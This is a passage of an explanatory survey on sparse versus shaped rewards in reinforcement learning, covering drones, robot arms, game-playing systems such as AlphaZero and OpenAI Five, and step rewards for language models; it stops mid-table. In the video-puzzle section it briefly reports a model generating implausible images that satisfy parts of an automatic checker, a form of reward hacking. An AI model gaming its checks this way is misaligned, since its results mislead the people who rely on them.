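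On the hardest track, only the drone trained with the sparser reward and against a competitor raced successfully. That drone won an average of 91.17% of its simulated races against the other three kinds, with 50 races for each pairing on each track. It beat the drone trained alone with the progress reward in all 50 races on the clear figure-eight and in 42 of 50 on the clear complex track, where the progress reward works best. Its lowest win rates were 62% against the drone trained alone with the sparser reward and 66% against the drone trained with the progress and overtaking rewards, both on the figure-eight.

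The average overstates the gap because in five of the twelve pairings, the opponent could not reliably fly the course. The lone drones had also never met another drone in training, so some of their losses may come from inexperience with traffic. But inexperience can't explain why drones trained with a competitor and the progress reward often did worse than lone drones with the same reward, and still failed on the obstacle tracks. Competition helped only when combined with the sparser reward. Pasumarti and colleagues think competition leads the drones to try a wider range of behaviour during training. The opponent also improves along with the learner, as in self-play in board games.

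The sparser reward still arrives several times a lap, as drones pass through gates, but passing the gates is part of the rules of a race. Pasumarti and colleagues removed the designer's idea of how to fly from one gate to the next. The drones then developed tactics that the reward did not specify. One drone with a narrow lead swung wide as it entered a gate and forced its opponent into the frame. Drones also slowed from an average of 5.9 to 5.3 metres per second once their opponent had crashed, since they no longer needed to take risks.

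The real-world results are weak evidence because each pairing raced only three times. Only the drone trained with the sparser reward and a competitor completed the real figure-eight with obstacles. Its real and simulated speeds differed by 0.43 metres per second, compared with 0.76 for the drone trained alone with the progress reward. But it drew all three races against the drone trained with the progress and overtaking rewards, which flew poorly and lost to every other opponent. In two of those races, the sparser-reward drone was clearly ahead when it crashed because of the other drone's erratic flying.

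Training also varied more with competition and the sparser reward. In three training runs, the lone drones with the progress reward had nearly identical learning curves. In the three competitive runs, the curves went up and down as one drone and then the other took the lead, but all three runs ended with strong drones.

### Reaching for a target

Vasan and colleagues trained their simulated two-jointed arm 30 times with each of the guiding, contact and minimum-time rewards, using the same algorithm and settings. The arm learned fastest with the guiding reward, which depends on the distance to the target. It learned most slowly, and varied most between runs, with the minimum-time reward of −1 per step.

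After training, the order reversed. The minimum-time agents reached a large target about three times as fast as the guiding-reward agents and a small one about twice as fast, and they stayed on the target longer. They also scored as well as the guiding-reward agents on the guiding reward itself with the large target, and higher with the small one. If the guiding reward had only favoured a different way of moving, the agents trained on it should have scored higher on it. So the guiding-reward agents, like the drones at the obstacles, seem to have earned less of their own reward than they could have.

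Like the minimum-time reward, the contact reward contains none of the designer's ideas about progress. Yet agents trained on it did only about as well as the guiding-reward agents, or slightly better, even when Vasan and colleagues scored both on the contact reward. Removing the distance term was therefore not enough to produce the large improvement.

The rules for ending an episode may explain much of the rest. With the guiding and contact rewards, every episode lasted 1,000 steps whatever the arm did. With the minimum-time reward, the episode ended only when the fingertip reached the target while barely moving. If time ran out, the arm moved to a new starting position, but the target stayed the same. These agents had to learn to stop, which probably helped them stay on the target in the final test. The other agents had much less reason to learn this and struggled to stop on the target.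 The experiment shows that the minimum-time version of the task is better as a whole, but not how much of the advantage comes from leaving out the guidance.

On two real robot arms, the minimum-time agents had a much smaller advantage. They were only slightly faster than the agents trained with the guiding reward and stayed on the target somewhat longer. The guiding reward was based on how much of the camera image the target filled and how close the target was to the centre.

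The sparse reward also worked only if the arm sometimes succeeded by accident. Vasan and colleagues counted how often an untrained agent moving at random hit the target in 20,000 steps, and found that this count predicted how well training would go. They considered ten hits enough. The count depends partly on the time limit for each attempt. One of the real arms hit its target about 13 times with a limit of 6 seconds but only about 8 times with a limit of 30 seconds, because long attempts can leave the arm stuck somewhere useless. Designers who use a sparse reward may therefore still have to adjust the task to make accidental success likely enough.

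### When a straight line is best

Oppliger, Stifter and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning*, found no difference in final performance between a dense and a sparse reward. Their agent turns a crystal until one of its main axes lines up with an X-ray beam, a job that usually takes an experienced person. It sees only the pattern of spots that the crystal scatters onto a detector. At step *t*, the dense reward is

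R<sub>t</sub> = 100(d<sub>t−1</sub> − d<sub>t</sub>) / (d<sub>0</sub>√t)

where d<sub>t</sub> is the angle that remains to the nearest target and d<sub>0</sub> is the angle at the start. The agent earns another 100 for getting within five degrees in at most 50 steps. The sparse version keeps this final 100 but replaces the rest with −1 per step. In five training runs with each reward on simulated cubic crystals, the agents with the sparse reward learned more slowly but performed equally well by the end.

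A ceiling on performance would be surprising here. Nothing stands between the crystal and its target, so the best route is to turn it directly towards the target. Looping doesn't help the agent either. Because of the √t, each degree counts for less as the episode goes on, so an agent that backs away and returns loses more reward on the way out than it gains on the way back.

Even with the dense reward, the agents learned to follow lines of high symmetry in the pattern, much as human experts do, rather than turning the crystal straight towards the target. Their paths bunched together into what Oppliger and colleagues call "highways", which the designers had not written into the reward. The reward measures an angle that the agent does not observe, so the agent has to find its way by what is visible in the pattern.

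The test covered only cubic crystals, which have the most equivalent targets and so took the agents the fewest steps to align. The two rewards might have produced different results on the harder crystal types.

### When success is too rare

*Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sparse reward worked on one puzzle and failed almost completely on another. The model, which generates videos of puzzles being solved, first learned to imitate videos of correct solutions and was then trained by reinforcement learning. With a reward of 1 for a solved puzzle and 0 for anything else, its success rate on mazes rose from 66.1% to 72.9% over 1,000 training steps. On FlowFree, a puzzle in which the player joins pairs of coloured dots with paths that don't cross, its success rate went from 2.4% to 2.5%.

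The training algorithm makes a group of 16 attempts at the same puzzle, compares their rewards and makes the better attempts more likely. If all 16 fail, they all score 0 and the model learns nothing from them. At a success rate of 2.4%, this would happen in about two thirds of groups if every puzzle were equally hard. The few successes probably cluster on the easiest puzzles, so the actual share is probably higher. At a success rate of 66%, almost every group contains both successes and failures.

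Zhu and colleagues therefore gave partial credit. For FlowFree, the score combined four measures: whether valid paths joined the dots, whether the dots stayed where they were, whether each colour formed a connected region, and how much of the grid the paths filled. The success rate rose to 7.9%. On Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares, it rose from 2.9% to 6.1%. On mazes, partial credit reached 72.2%, no better than the sparse reward. (With 1,000 test mazes, a gap of 0.7 percentage points is well within chance.)

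Unlike the drones' progress reward, this partial credit is given only once, after the video is complete, and a correct solution earns full marks on every measure. The model never has to give up credit on the way to a better answer, so the best possible policy still solves the puzzles. But a model that can't solve a puzzle may learn to earn only the easier marks. Valid paths, the measure closest to an actual solution, had the smallest weight in the FlowFree score, at 0.15 out of 1. In a version without the usual penalty for drifting from the original model, Zhu and colleagues also saw implausible images that satisfied parts of the automatic checker, which is a form of reward hacking.

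### Learning from a single goal

Agents do not always need to succeed by accident before they can learn a task. In *A Single Goal is All You Need*, Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024) gave an agent no reward, only one example of the state it should reach, such as a peg inside a hole. Three of their four tasks used a simulated robot arm, and random movements never solved any of these in 600,000 attempts. Their agent first put a lid on a box after about 3,200 attempts and first got the peg into the hole after about 15,900.

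The agent used contrastive reinforcement learning, in which it learns to predict which states are likely to follow each action. It can learn this even from failed attempts, because they also show which states follow which actions. It then chooses the actions it predicts are most likely to lead to the goal. Before it first succeeded, it had learned to move its hand, then to push objects, then to pick them up. Calling this "without rewards" is slightly misleading, because with a finite number of states, the objective is the same as that of a sparse reward of 1 for every step spent at the goal, though the agent learns from it in a different way.

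Liu and colleagues also tried Soft Actor-Critic, a standard algorithm, with a dense reward designed for each task. The algorithm hardly ever reached the goal, although its reward kept rising during training. It hardly ever succeeded with a sparse reward either, and the large difference in success was between algorithms, so this result does not prove that the dense reward was at fault.

Liu and colleagues also compared two versions of the same contrastive algorithm. One always aimed for the final goal, while the other practised on goals that people had chosen, ranging from easy to hard. Like intermediate rewards, these goals are meant to give the agent something within its reach. But aiming only for the final goal led to considerably higher success rates on all four tasks. Liu and colleagues can't fully explain this, but they showed that the result depends on the structure of the network that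 makes the predictions, since a different structure worked much worse.

All five training runs solved the arm tasks, but the agents used different methods. To move a block from one bin to another, one agent pushed it against the wall of the bin and flicked it over. Another picked it up and put it down gently, and a third chose between these two methods depending on where the block started. Someone who knew the goal could therefore have predicted the result of training, but not how the agent would move the block.

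### Rewards fitted to one algorithm

An experiment that compares one shaped reward with one sparse reward also tests how well each was tuned. In *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox reports that 92% of 24 surveyed reinforcement-learning experts had designed their most recent reward by trial and error. In this process, the designer trains an agent, looks at what it does, and changes the reward until the behaviour looks right.

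Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, showed that designing a reward by trial and error can fit it too closely to the algorithm the designer uses. In their experiments, the reward that produced the best performance with one algorithm or group of settings could be suboptimal with another. The problem resembles overfitting in ordinary machine learning, where a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones.

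Overfitting could bias a comparison in either direction. A dense reward tuned for months with one algorithm will look better with that algorithm than with another, while one taken from earlier work may look worse than it could after tuning. Pasumarti and colleagues tuned all their baselines, whereas Vasan and colleagues based their guiding reward on earlier work and used the same settings throughout. Neither team tested whether its result held across several learning algorithms. Overfitting also matters for the alignment argument, because a reward that produced the intended behaviour in one system may not produce it in the next.

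Knox recommends writing a reward for the true objective first, adding any shaping separately, and plotting both returns during training. If the shaped return keeps rising while the true return doesn't, the agent is getting better at the wrong thing. Without the second plot, a designer could miss a failure like that of Liu and colleagues' Soft Actor-Critic agent, whose reward rose while it almost never reached the goal. Designers rarely separate shaping from the true objective. Knox and colleagues reviewed eight self-driving papers that used shaping and whose rewards they knew in full, and none stated which part of the reward was shaping and which was the true objective.

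The same review shows that a combined reward can rank a crash above a safe outcome. In Knox's simplified example, a car earns 1 for each stretch of road it covers and loses 1 for a crash. A car that covers four stretches and then crashes has a return of 3, while a car that stays safely parked has 0. Of the nine published rewards that Knox and colleagues could check in this way, seven gave a higher return to a drive that crashed halfway than to staying parked.

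### Holding a robot to its designer's numbers

Jeon, Heim and colleagues, in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, tested whether a reward can keep an agent to a particular way of doing a task. They trained a simulated humanoid robot to run at a given speed and turning rate, with small penalties for jerky movements, high torque and similar faults. To these basic rewards they added three for the running style they wanted: an upright torso, a body height of 0.6 metres, and legs that point forward and move symmetrically.

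One version of the robot earned a direct reward at every step for meeting these preferences. A second used the same quantities as potentials, so it earned reward only when they improved. A third had only the basic rewards. Each version had ten training runs.

The unshaped, potential-based and direct versions reached similar scores on the basic rewards, with the potential-based version slightly highest and the direct version slightly lowest. The unshaped robots ran with their legs turned inward, probably because this had kept them from falling early in training, and they often failed in fast turns. Both kinds of shaping corrected this gait.

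With the direct reward, the robot ran at an average height of 0.596 metres, within half a centimetre of the height its designers had picked by hand. With the potentials, it ran at 0.639 metres. Both kinds of shaping were meant to encourage the same height, but only the direct reward kept the robot close to it. This is the clearest experimental support for the claim that shaping can tie an agent to its designer's way of doing a task, and it agrees with the theorem that potentials have no lasting effect on an agent's behaviour.

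The potentials were not quite the ones in the theorem. The agent's discount rate was 0.99, but Jeon and colleagues found that training was unstable when they used it in the potentials, so they set it to 1 there. The added reward was then

Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [0.99Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + 0.01Φ(s′)

The part in square brackets is the exact potential-based reward. The rest is a small direct reward, a hundredth the size of Φ, for doing what the designers wanted. It could in principle change the best policy, but it was evidently too weak to keep the robot at 0.6 metres.

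The potential-based version was also the most consistent. At the end of training, the variance between its ten runs on the basic rewards was 0.946, against 1.905 for direct shaping and 2.025 for no shaping. Direct shaping controlled the robot's height closely but made its overall score only slightly more repeatable. Even the basic rewards arrived at every step, so the experiment compares kinds of shaping rather than shaped and sparse rewards.

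### When a ceiling appears

Jeon and colleagues then varied the weight of each added reward from a tenth of its normal size to ten times that size. Performance on the basic rewards changed little with potentials, but with direct rewards it fell as the weights grew, because the robots satisfied the added rewards by running less well. The reward for an upright torso had lowered performance only slightly at its normal weight, but it did the most harm when weighted heavily, because a runner's torso naturally sways and leans into turns.

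Intermediate rewards therefore place a lasting limit on an agent's capability only if they conflict with what the task needs and are large enough to outweigh the task reward. A reward for turning a crystal towards its target creates no such conflict, however large it is. Neither does partial credit for a puzzle, as long as a full solution earns the most. Without a conflict, an agent can still fall short because it explores too little, as the drones at the obstacles probably did, but better exploration could fix that.

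Whether a comparison reveals a ceiling also depends on how long training runs. Sparse rewards started behind in both the reaching and crystal experiments, so a researcher who stopped early would have preferred the dense reward in both. The choice of agents matters too. On the complex track with obstacles, both lone drones scored 0%. Anyone who tested only those two would have concluded that the choice of reward made no difference, but the sparser reward worked there once the drone had a competitor.

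## What AlphaZero and other game-playing systems show

On the hardest drone-racing track, the sparser reward worked only when the drone had a competitor. AlphaZero also combines a reward for winning with an opponent that improves as the learner does, on a far larger scale. It reached superhuman strength in three board games without hand-designed intermediate rewards. But other systems have beaten the best human players, or nearly all of them, with rewards that contain a lot of human knowledge about the game.

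### How AlphaZero learns

AlphaZero starts with the rules of a game and a neural network with random settings. For any position, the network outputs a probability p for each possible move and a value v between −1 and 1, which estimates the final result for the player whose turn it is. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a training loop with three steps.

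1. Before each move, AlphaZero searches. It runs many simulations from the current position, and at each step of a simulation it follows the move with the highest value of Q + c · p · √N / (1 + n). Here Q is the average value that the search has found after that move, n is how often it has tried the move, N is how often it has tried all the moves in that position together, and c is a constant. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network estimates its value, and the averages along the path change accordingly.
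2. AlphaZero picks its move in proportion to how often the search tried each one. The same network plays both sides. When the game ends, the rules determine the result z, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. This is the only reward.
3. Training adjusts the network to reduce (z − v)² − Σ π log p for each position, where π is the share of simulations that went to each move. The first part moves v towards the actual result, and the second moves p towards the search's choices. (A further term keeps the network's weights small.) The adjusted network then plays the next games.

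The search usually chooses better moves than the network alone, so the network is trained to copy the search's choices. Suppose there are two legal moves, A and B, and the network gives A a probability of 90% and B 10%. After 100 simulations, 80 through A and 20 through B, the average value is 0.1 for A and 0.4 for B. With c = 1.1, the formula gives about 0.22 for A and 0.45 for B, so the next simulation goes through B. If B keeps its lead, it ends up with most of the simulations, and training raises the probability the network gives B in similar positions.

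### Intermediate feedback without a designer

AlphaZero receives only one reward per game, but it can also judge moves using its value estimate, v. Every position in a finished game becomes a training example for v, with the game's result as the target. One game is weak evidence about an early position, because a player may blunder after a good opening. Over many games, though, the network learns which positions tend to lead to wins. It can probably learn this soonest for positions near the end, where few moves remain that could change the result.

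Once the value estimate v is informative, the search no longer has to play each line to the end. Even sixty moves before the game ends, it can rank one move above another because the positions that follow have higher estimated values. AlphaZero therefore has dense feedback, but it learned this from the results of its own games.

AlphaZero's v, its estimate of a game's outcome from a given position, serves the same purpose as the position scores that Sorg and colleagues found equivalent to potentials. Unlike a designer's potential, which stays as written, v keeps changing during training as AlphaZero corrects it with the results of new games. Stockfish, the champion chess program of 2016, scored positions on features people had chosen, including material, pawn structure and king safety, with weights its developers set partly by hand.

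### The matches and what they compare

After training, AlphaZero played 100 games against a leading program in each game, with one minute per move:

| Game | Opponent | Won | Drawn | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero, trained for three days | 60 | – | 40 |

AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training and Elmo after less than two, though it used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips. The same algorithm learned chess, shogi and Go, but each game needed its own network. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well.

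The chess match comes closest of the three to testing a learned measure of progress against a hand-designed one, but the comparison is loose. Stockfish's position score guided its search but was never a reward for a learning agent. The two programs also used different search methods and hardware, and Stockfish examined 70 million positions per second while AlphaZero examined 80,000.

People cite AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's immediate predecessor, more often than AlphaZero as evidence that human knowledge holds machines back. Earlier versions of AlphaGo first learned from thousands of human games. According to DeepMind (2017), AlphaGo Zero skipped this stage, started from random play and won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017) quotes computer scientist Satinder Singh, who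 took the result to suggest that reinforcement learning can do much better than systems that rely on human expertise.

AlphaGo Zero and the earlier AlphaGo differed in whether they learned from human games and in the design of their network and search, but not in their reward. Both learned from self-play, AlphaGo after first studying human games, and both earned reward only for the result. Silver and colleagues also did not compare AlphaZero with a version that earned extra reward for, say, capturing pieces. AlphaGo Zero shows that human games, one kind of human knowledge, were unnecessary in Go and perhaps harmful. Concluding that shaped rewards would have limited it requires assuming that rewards written by people affect learning in the same way as examples played by people. The two differ in at least one way, because human games gave AlphaGo a starting point that later experience could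 correct, as Sutton and Barto recommend, while a shaped reward may stay in place throughout training.

### Why a reward for winning was enough

Four features of board games make such a sparse reward workable. One is that they can be simulated perfectly. The rules fit into a short program, so AlphaZero can try out moves in its search and play millions of practice games at no risk. MuZero, a later DeepMind system, searched with a learned model of how the game responds to moves instead of the rules, and it reached about AlphaZero's strength in the same three games. But it still needed the real game for practice.

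Board games are also short. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) gives typical lengths of 80 moves for chess and 150 for Go, compared with about 20,000 decisions in a match of the video game Dota 2. A short game has fewer moves among which to divide the credit for a win, and even random play reaches a result reasonably soon.

Self-play also gives an agent an opponent as strong as itself. Whenever one side loses, the other wins, so even a beginner sees as many wins as losses. Unless every game is a draw, it always has some successes to learn from. The video model of Zhu and colleagues, by contrast, got stuck on FlowFree puzzles because it never succeeded.

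Finally, the result of a game is hard to fake. A chess program can't claim a checkmate that the rules don't recognise, whereas FlowFree could give partial credit to implausible images. But a win in self-play shows only that a program can beat a copy of itself. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports attacks on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, by opponents trained specifically to beat it. Self-play had evidently left weaknesses that ordinary opponents did not find.

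Dota 2 and StarCraft II offer a simulator, opponents and a reliable result, but their matches last for thousands of decisions. In both games, the developers of the leading systems added human knowledge to the reward.

### OpenAI Five

In Dota 2, a team of five heroes wins by destroying the main building in the opposing team's base. OpenAI Five, a system that learned by self-play, beat the world champions, Team OG, by two games to none in April 2019. It then won 7,215 of 7,257 public games (99.4%), although 3,140 of those wins came from games that the human players abandoned. It could play only 17 of the game's 117 heroes, and hand-written scripts bought its items.

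Berner and colleagues wrote the reward at the start of the project from what team members knew about the game, and later made only minor changes. It rewarded things that human players generally consider good:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 |
| Destroying an enemy barracks | 6 |
| Destroying a third-tier tower | 4.5 |
| Each unit of gold gained | 0.006 |
| Each point of experience gained | 0.002 |
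| Death of one's own hero | −1 |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 |
| Each second in the wrong lane of the map | −0.15 |

Killing an enemy carries a penalty because the kill also brings so much gold and experience that the total reward would otherwise have been too high. The full list of rewards resembles the chess reward that Sutton and Barto warn against. At the start of a game, gaining 1,000 gold earns a reward of 6, which is more than the reward for winning.

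Two adjustments reduce this danger. Each hero's reward falls by the average reward of the enemy heroes, so trading gains evenly with the other side earns nothing. Every reward except the one for winning also shrinks by 40% every ten minutes of play. After 38 minutes, about the length of the first game against OG, destroying a barracks was worth about 0.86, while winning was still worth 5.

The intermediate rewards mattered most early in training, when the agent discounted the future heavily. With the 180-second horizon that Berner and colleagues used in their smaller experiments, the reward of 5 for a win is discounted to about 0.18 when the win is ten minutes away, too little to outweigh the reward for nearby gold. OpenAI Five's own horizon grew from 60 to 840 seconds over the project, and at 840 seconds the same win is worth about 2.4. Lengthening the horizon resembles Cheng and colleagues'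 method, which starts with strong guidance and gradually reduces it.

Berner and colleagues say that they modelled their reward loosely on potential-based shaping, but that its guarantee of leaving the best policy unchanged doesn't apply. Under potential-based shaping, a hero rewarded for gaining gold would give back that reward when it spent or lost the gold, but here it keeps the reward. Their reward could therefore have changed which policy is best and limited how well the agent could play.

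If the hand-designed reward limited how well an agent could play, OpenAI Five had not reached that limit. Berner and colleagues trained a second agent, Rerun, from scratch in the final version of the training system. With about a fifth of the computing power, Rerun eventually won over 98% of its games against OpenAI Five, and it was still improving when they stopped training it. The reward had hardly changed, so it can't have been what kept OpenAI Five from playing that well.

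The designers' influence on its style of play is harder to judge. Berner and colleagues think the shaped reward probably affected that style. The final agent played broadly as people do, such as by concentrating resources on its strongest heroes. But despite a penalty for being in the wrong lane, it moved heroes around the map far more than human players do. It also attacked with badly wounded heroes when people would have been cautious.

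In one small experiment without the intermediate rewards, the agent's reward depended only on whether it won or lost, and its horizon was one hour instead of three minutes. It reached a rating of 155 on a scale where random play scores 0 and a lead of about 8.3 points corresponds to an 80% win rate. A scripted program that could beat beginners rated about 100. The win-only agent needed much more experience than the shaped one to reach its rating. It was weak in the opening but had learned to coordinate fights late in the game, as one would expect if credit for a win reaches the last decisions first.

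Berner and colleagues were surprised by how much the agent learned from a win-only reward. The version that beat OG was rated 254, but it had far more computing power, so the gap doesn't measure the value of the intermediate rewards. The experiment shows that a win-only reward can produce competent play in Dota 2. It is unknown whether it would eventually overtake the shaped reward.

### AlphaStar

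AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for StarCraft II, drew on human players' knowledge more than its designers'. Much in StarCraft depends on the build order, the sequence in which a player produces buildings and units. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues first trained a network to imitate recorded human games (*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*). Then, during reinforcement learning, they rewarded the agent for winning. In some games they also showed it a strategy from a human game, such as a build order, and rewarded it for following that strategy. They penalized it throughout this stage whenever its choices moved away from those of the imitating network.

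Vinyals and colleagues added these terms because they did not expect the agent to discover new strategies by trial and error. An agent that has learned to fight with ground units, for example, does worse than before if it builds a few aircraft and uses them badly. Aircraft help only after a long series of correct decisions, which random exploration almost never produces. The added terms led the agent through this period of worse results. The drones that could not get around an obstacle probably had the same difficulty, but their shaped reward discouraged the detour.

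In a simplified test with one map and one pairing of the game's three races, adding human data in stages steadily raised the agent's Elo rating, a standard measure of playing strength:

| Use of human data | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| With the penalty for leaving the imitated policy | 1,400 |
| With human strategies to follow as well | 1,540 |

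In StarCraft, the terms that tied the agent to human play account for most of the gain over imitation. The AlphaGo Zero result might lead one to expect the opposite. The test does not rule out that human data limits how good an agent can become, because every version had the same limited amount of training, and one without human data might improve for much longer. But StarCraft's many strategies also make it a poor game for simple self-play, since an agent can cycle between them, learning A to beat C, B to beat A and C to beat B. Vinyals and colleagues used a league of varied opponents to prevent this, though even the league started with agents that had learned from human games (DeepMind, 2019).

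The final AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of human players on the official server, while the version trained only by imitation ranked above 84%. In these matches, AlphaStar chose its own strategy rather than following a human one. The reward for build orders had served mainly to keep a wide range of strategies in use during training, so it did not restrict the finished agent to any one of them.

### Winning by more

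In Go, the winner is the player with the higher score, so a designer might also reward the margin. This does not reward intermediate steps, since the score counts only at the end, but it adds something to the true objective of winning. KataGo, which otherwise learns much like AlphaZero, does this with a formula that Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, sets out. A win is worth 1 and a loss −1. To this KataGo adds

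c · (2/π) · arctan((x − x<sub>0</sub>) / b)

where x is the final margin, x<sub>0</sub> is the margin that the program currently expects, b is the width of the board, and c was 0.5 at first and 0.4 for most of training. The bonus always lies between −c and c, so the narrowest win is worth at least 0.6 and the narrowest loss at most −0.6 when c is 0.4. No margin can make a loss better than a win.

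Pasqualini, Morandin and colleagues (2022), in *Leela Zero Score*, trained a Go program on a small 9×9 board and rewarded it only for the score margin. Its progress stopped early. They tested it against networks from SAI, a similar program trained on winning. It won 48% of its games against a network rated about 3,000 and 15.5% against one rated about 3,500. It also lost 14 of 15 games to a strong human amateur. In balanced positions it repeatedly tried to extend its lead instead of settling for a narrow win, and lost as a result.

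Maximising the chance of winning and maximising the margin conflict when the outcome is uncertain. With perfect play they would not, because a player who can force a win can also force a positive margin. For example, a player might have to choose between a certain win by 1 point and a gamble with equal chances of winning by 20 and losing by 5. The gamble has an average margin of 7.5, so a program that maximises the margin takes it and loses half the time. On a full-size board, if KataGo's predicted margin were a 1-point win, it would assign a value of 1.00 to the certain win and 0.06 to the gamble.

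KataGo can still accept a slightly lower chance of winning in return for more points. When c is 0.4, a sure gain of 10 points over the expected margin is worth about as much as 6 percentage points in the chance of winning. Wu accepted this to make the program more useful for analysing human games and games in which one side starts with an advantage. He did not claim that the bonus made KataGo stronger, and he did not test it separately.

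A different use of knowledge about Go did speed up training. KataGo's network also learns to predict the final score and which player will own each point on the board. If it loses because it misjudged one corner, these predictions help locate the error, which the result alone cannot do. The predictions are not rewards, so the program gains nothing by controlling a point except through its effect on the game. In two-day training runs, KataGo took about 1.65 times as long to reach a given strength without them. Together with many other improvements, they helped it overtake ELF OpenGo, Facebook's version of AlphaZero, with about a fiftieth of the computation.

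### Careless and imperfect play

Rewarding only the win also has drawbacks. *Self-Play Learning Without a Reward Metric* (Schmidt, Moran and colleagues, 2020) observes that AlphaZero-style programs often make obviously poor moves once a win seems certain, because winning by half a point earns the same reward as winning by fifty. Occasionally they lose the lead. AlphaZero also doesn't discount later rewards, so it gets no extra reward for winning sooner.

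Schmidt and colleagues demonstrated the problem in a simple game with two chess kings on a three-by-nine board. Each king tries to reach the far side or capture the other. One agent was rewarded only for the result, and another also got a bonus for winning quickly. For part of its training, the result-only agent held a winning position against a perfect player without finishing the game, until time ran out and the game counted as a draw. The agent with the bonus quickly learned perfect play. Schmidt and colleagues scored every agent by that same bonus, which favoured the agent trained on it, but the missed wins were also failures under the result-only reward.

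An agent can also win reliably without playing perfectly. Kong, Ram and Yu tested this in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) using Connect Four and Chomp, two games in which a computer can calculate the best moves exactly. Standard AlphaZero played both games well but could not consistently play the best moves. When the researchers also trained its network on those moves, it became perfect at Chomp and nearly perfect at Connect Four.

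This extra supervision supplied correct answers, which no designer has for chess or Go. It trained the network's choice of moves without changing the reward, and it raised the level of play. The result does not show how an ordinary designer's opinions about good moves would affect play, or whether a larger network and a deeper search would have closed the gap without help.

### Adding shaping to AlphaZero

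Boeckx and Neyt (2026), in *Integrating Potential-Based Reward Shaping into AlphaZero*, came closer to testing such opinions. They worked with Othello, in which players capture discs by trapping them between their own. Their potential Φ combined seven pieces of conventional wisdom about the game, such as holding the corners, keeping many moves available and avoiding squares next to an empty corner. In one version of AlphaZero, they changed the value of each new position in the search from v to

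v + 0.15 · (γΦ(new position) − Φ(previous position))

In a second version, the network had to predict Φ as an extra task, much as KataGo predicts who will own each point. A third version combined the two changes. Boeckx and Neyt counted how many rounds of training each version needed to win 75% of its games against Edax, a strong Othello program, at the highest level they used. They switched off all the added guidance for these games.

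Changing the search alone made learning slightly slower than standard AlphaZero. The extra prediction alone helped a little, but not in every case. Only the combination was consistently faster, and its advantage shrank with more simulations per move. Boeckx and Neyt suggest that a deeper search finds good strategies without guidance. If so, the designer's hints would be most useful to a program that can't look far ahead, as Sorg and colleagues found for planners with limited foresight.

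The guarantee in Ng and colleagues' theorem doesn't fully cover this method, even though the added term has the right form. The search adds only the last difference in potential, not every difference along the path, so the potentials don't cancel, and a position can look better just because the final move improved its potential. The network then learns to copy the search's altered choices, so it could in principle favour moves that fit the designer's idea of good play over better ones.

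The experiment can't show how far each version would eventually have improved, because it measured how quickly each one reached a fixed level. A program that would have stopped improving just above that level could get the same result as one that would have gone much further.

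## Step rewards and outcome rewards in language models

Language models begin reinforcement learning with far more human knowledge than AlphaZero had. They have learned to predict a huge amount of human text, so they can write plausible solutions to many problems before they earn any reward. Developers can then reward only the final answer (an outcome reward) or also reward the steps of the reasoning (step rewards).

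### Training on the final answer

A reasoning model writes out its working before answering. In outcome training, it attempts the same problem several times, and a program checks each answer, for instance by comparing it with the known solution or by running the model's code. A correct answer typically earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0.

GRPO, the algorithm that Zhu and colleagues adapted for their video puzzles, then scores each attempt by subtracting the average reward of all the attempts from its reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards. If 2 of 8 attempts are correct, each correct one scores about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes everything the model wrote in the correct attempts more likely and everything in the wrong attempts less likely.

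Good and bad steps in the same attempt therefore get the same reward, which is the credit assignment problem again. Training reinforces two errors that cancel out in a correct solution, and it discourages every step of a solution that goes wrong only in the last line. *ProCredit* (2026), which proposes a reward for progress, objects that outcome rewards discard "how much progress was made and when".

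### Where step rewards come from

To reward steps, a developer needs a judgement of each one. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) distinguishes two kinds of learned grader. An outcome reward model reads a problem q and a complete solution x, and estimates the probability that the final answer is correct. A process reward model estimates the probability that step t is correct, given the problem and the earlier steps:

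p<sub>t</sub> = PRM([q, x<sub>1:t−1</sub>], x<sub>t</sub>)

Both kinds learn from labelled examples. The labels for process reward models originally came from people. According to *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents for long tasks, the best-known collection, PRM800K, contains 800,000 human judgements of single steps. A stronger model can also supply the labels. In *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro marked each step as valid or invalid after seeing the correct answer, and a much smaller model learned to give the same marks. *LeanPRM* (2026) takes its labels from Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs.

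A method called Math-Shepherd scores a step by the results of its continuations, without judging the step directly. A model writes several continuations from that point, and the score depends on how many reach the right answer. If 6 of 8 do, the estimated chance of success is 0.75.

### Whose idea of a good step

A person who marks mathematical steps only as correct or incorrect does little to favor her own approach, because every valid proof consists of correct steps, including proofs she would never have found. She may still mistake an unfamiliar step for an error or miss an error that reads well, and a grader trained on her labels will learn to do the same. Her own idea of a good solution matters much more if she also judges whether a step is useful, because she then has to imagine how the solution will continue, and she can only imagine continuations she understands.

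Scoring a step by the estimated chance of success relies less on human judgment of what a good step looks like. A strange step scores well if the model usually reaches the right answer from it. The estimate resembles AlphaZero's value estimate, which also came from game results. But it has a bias of its own, because it depends on the model that writes the continuations. A very good step scores close to zero if this model can't build on it, while a wrong step scores well if the model usually corrects it.

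| Source of the step reward | What earns a high score | What people contribute |
|---|---|---|
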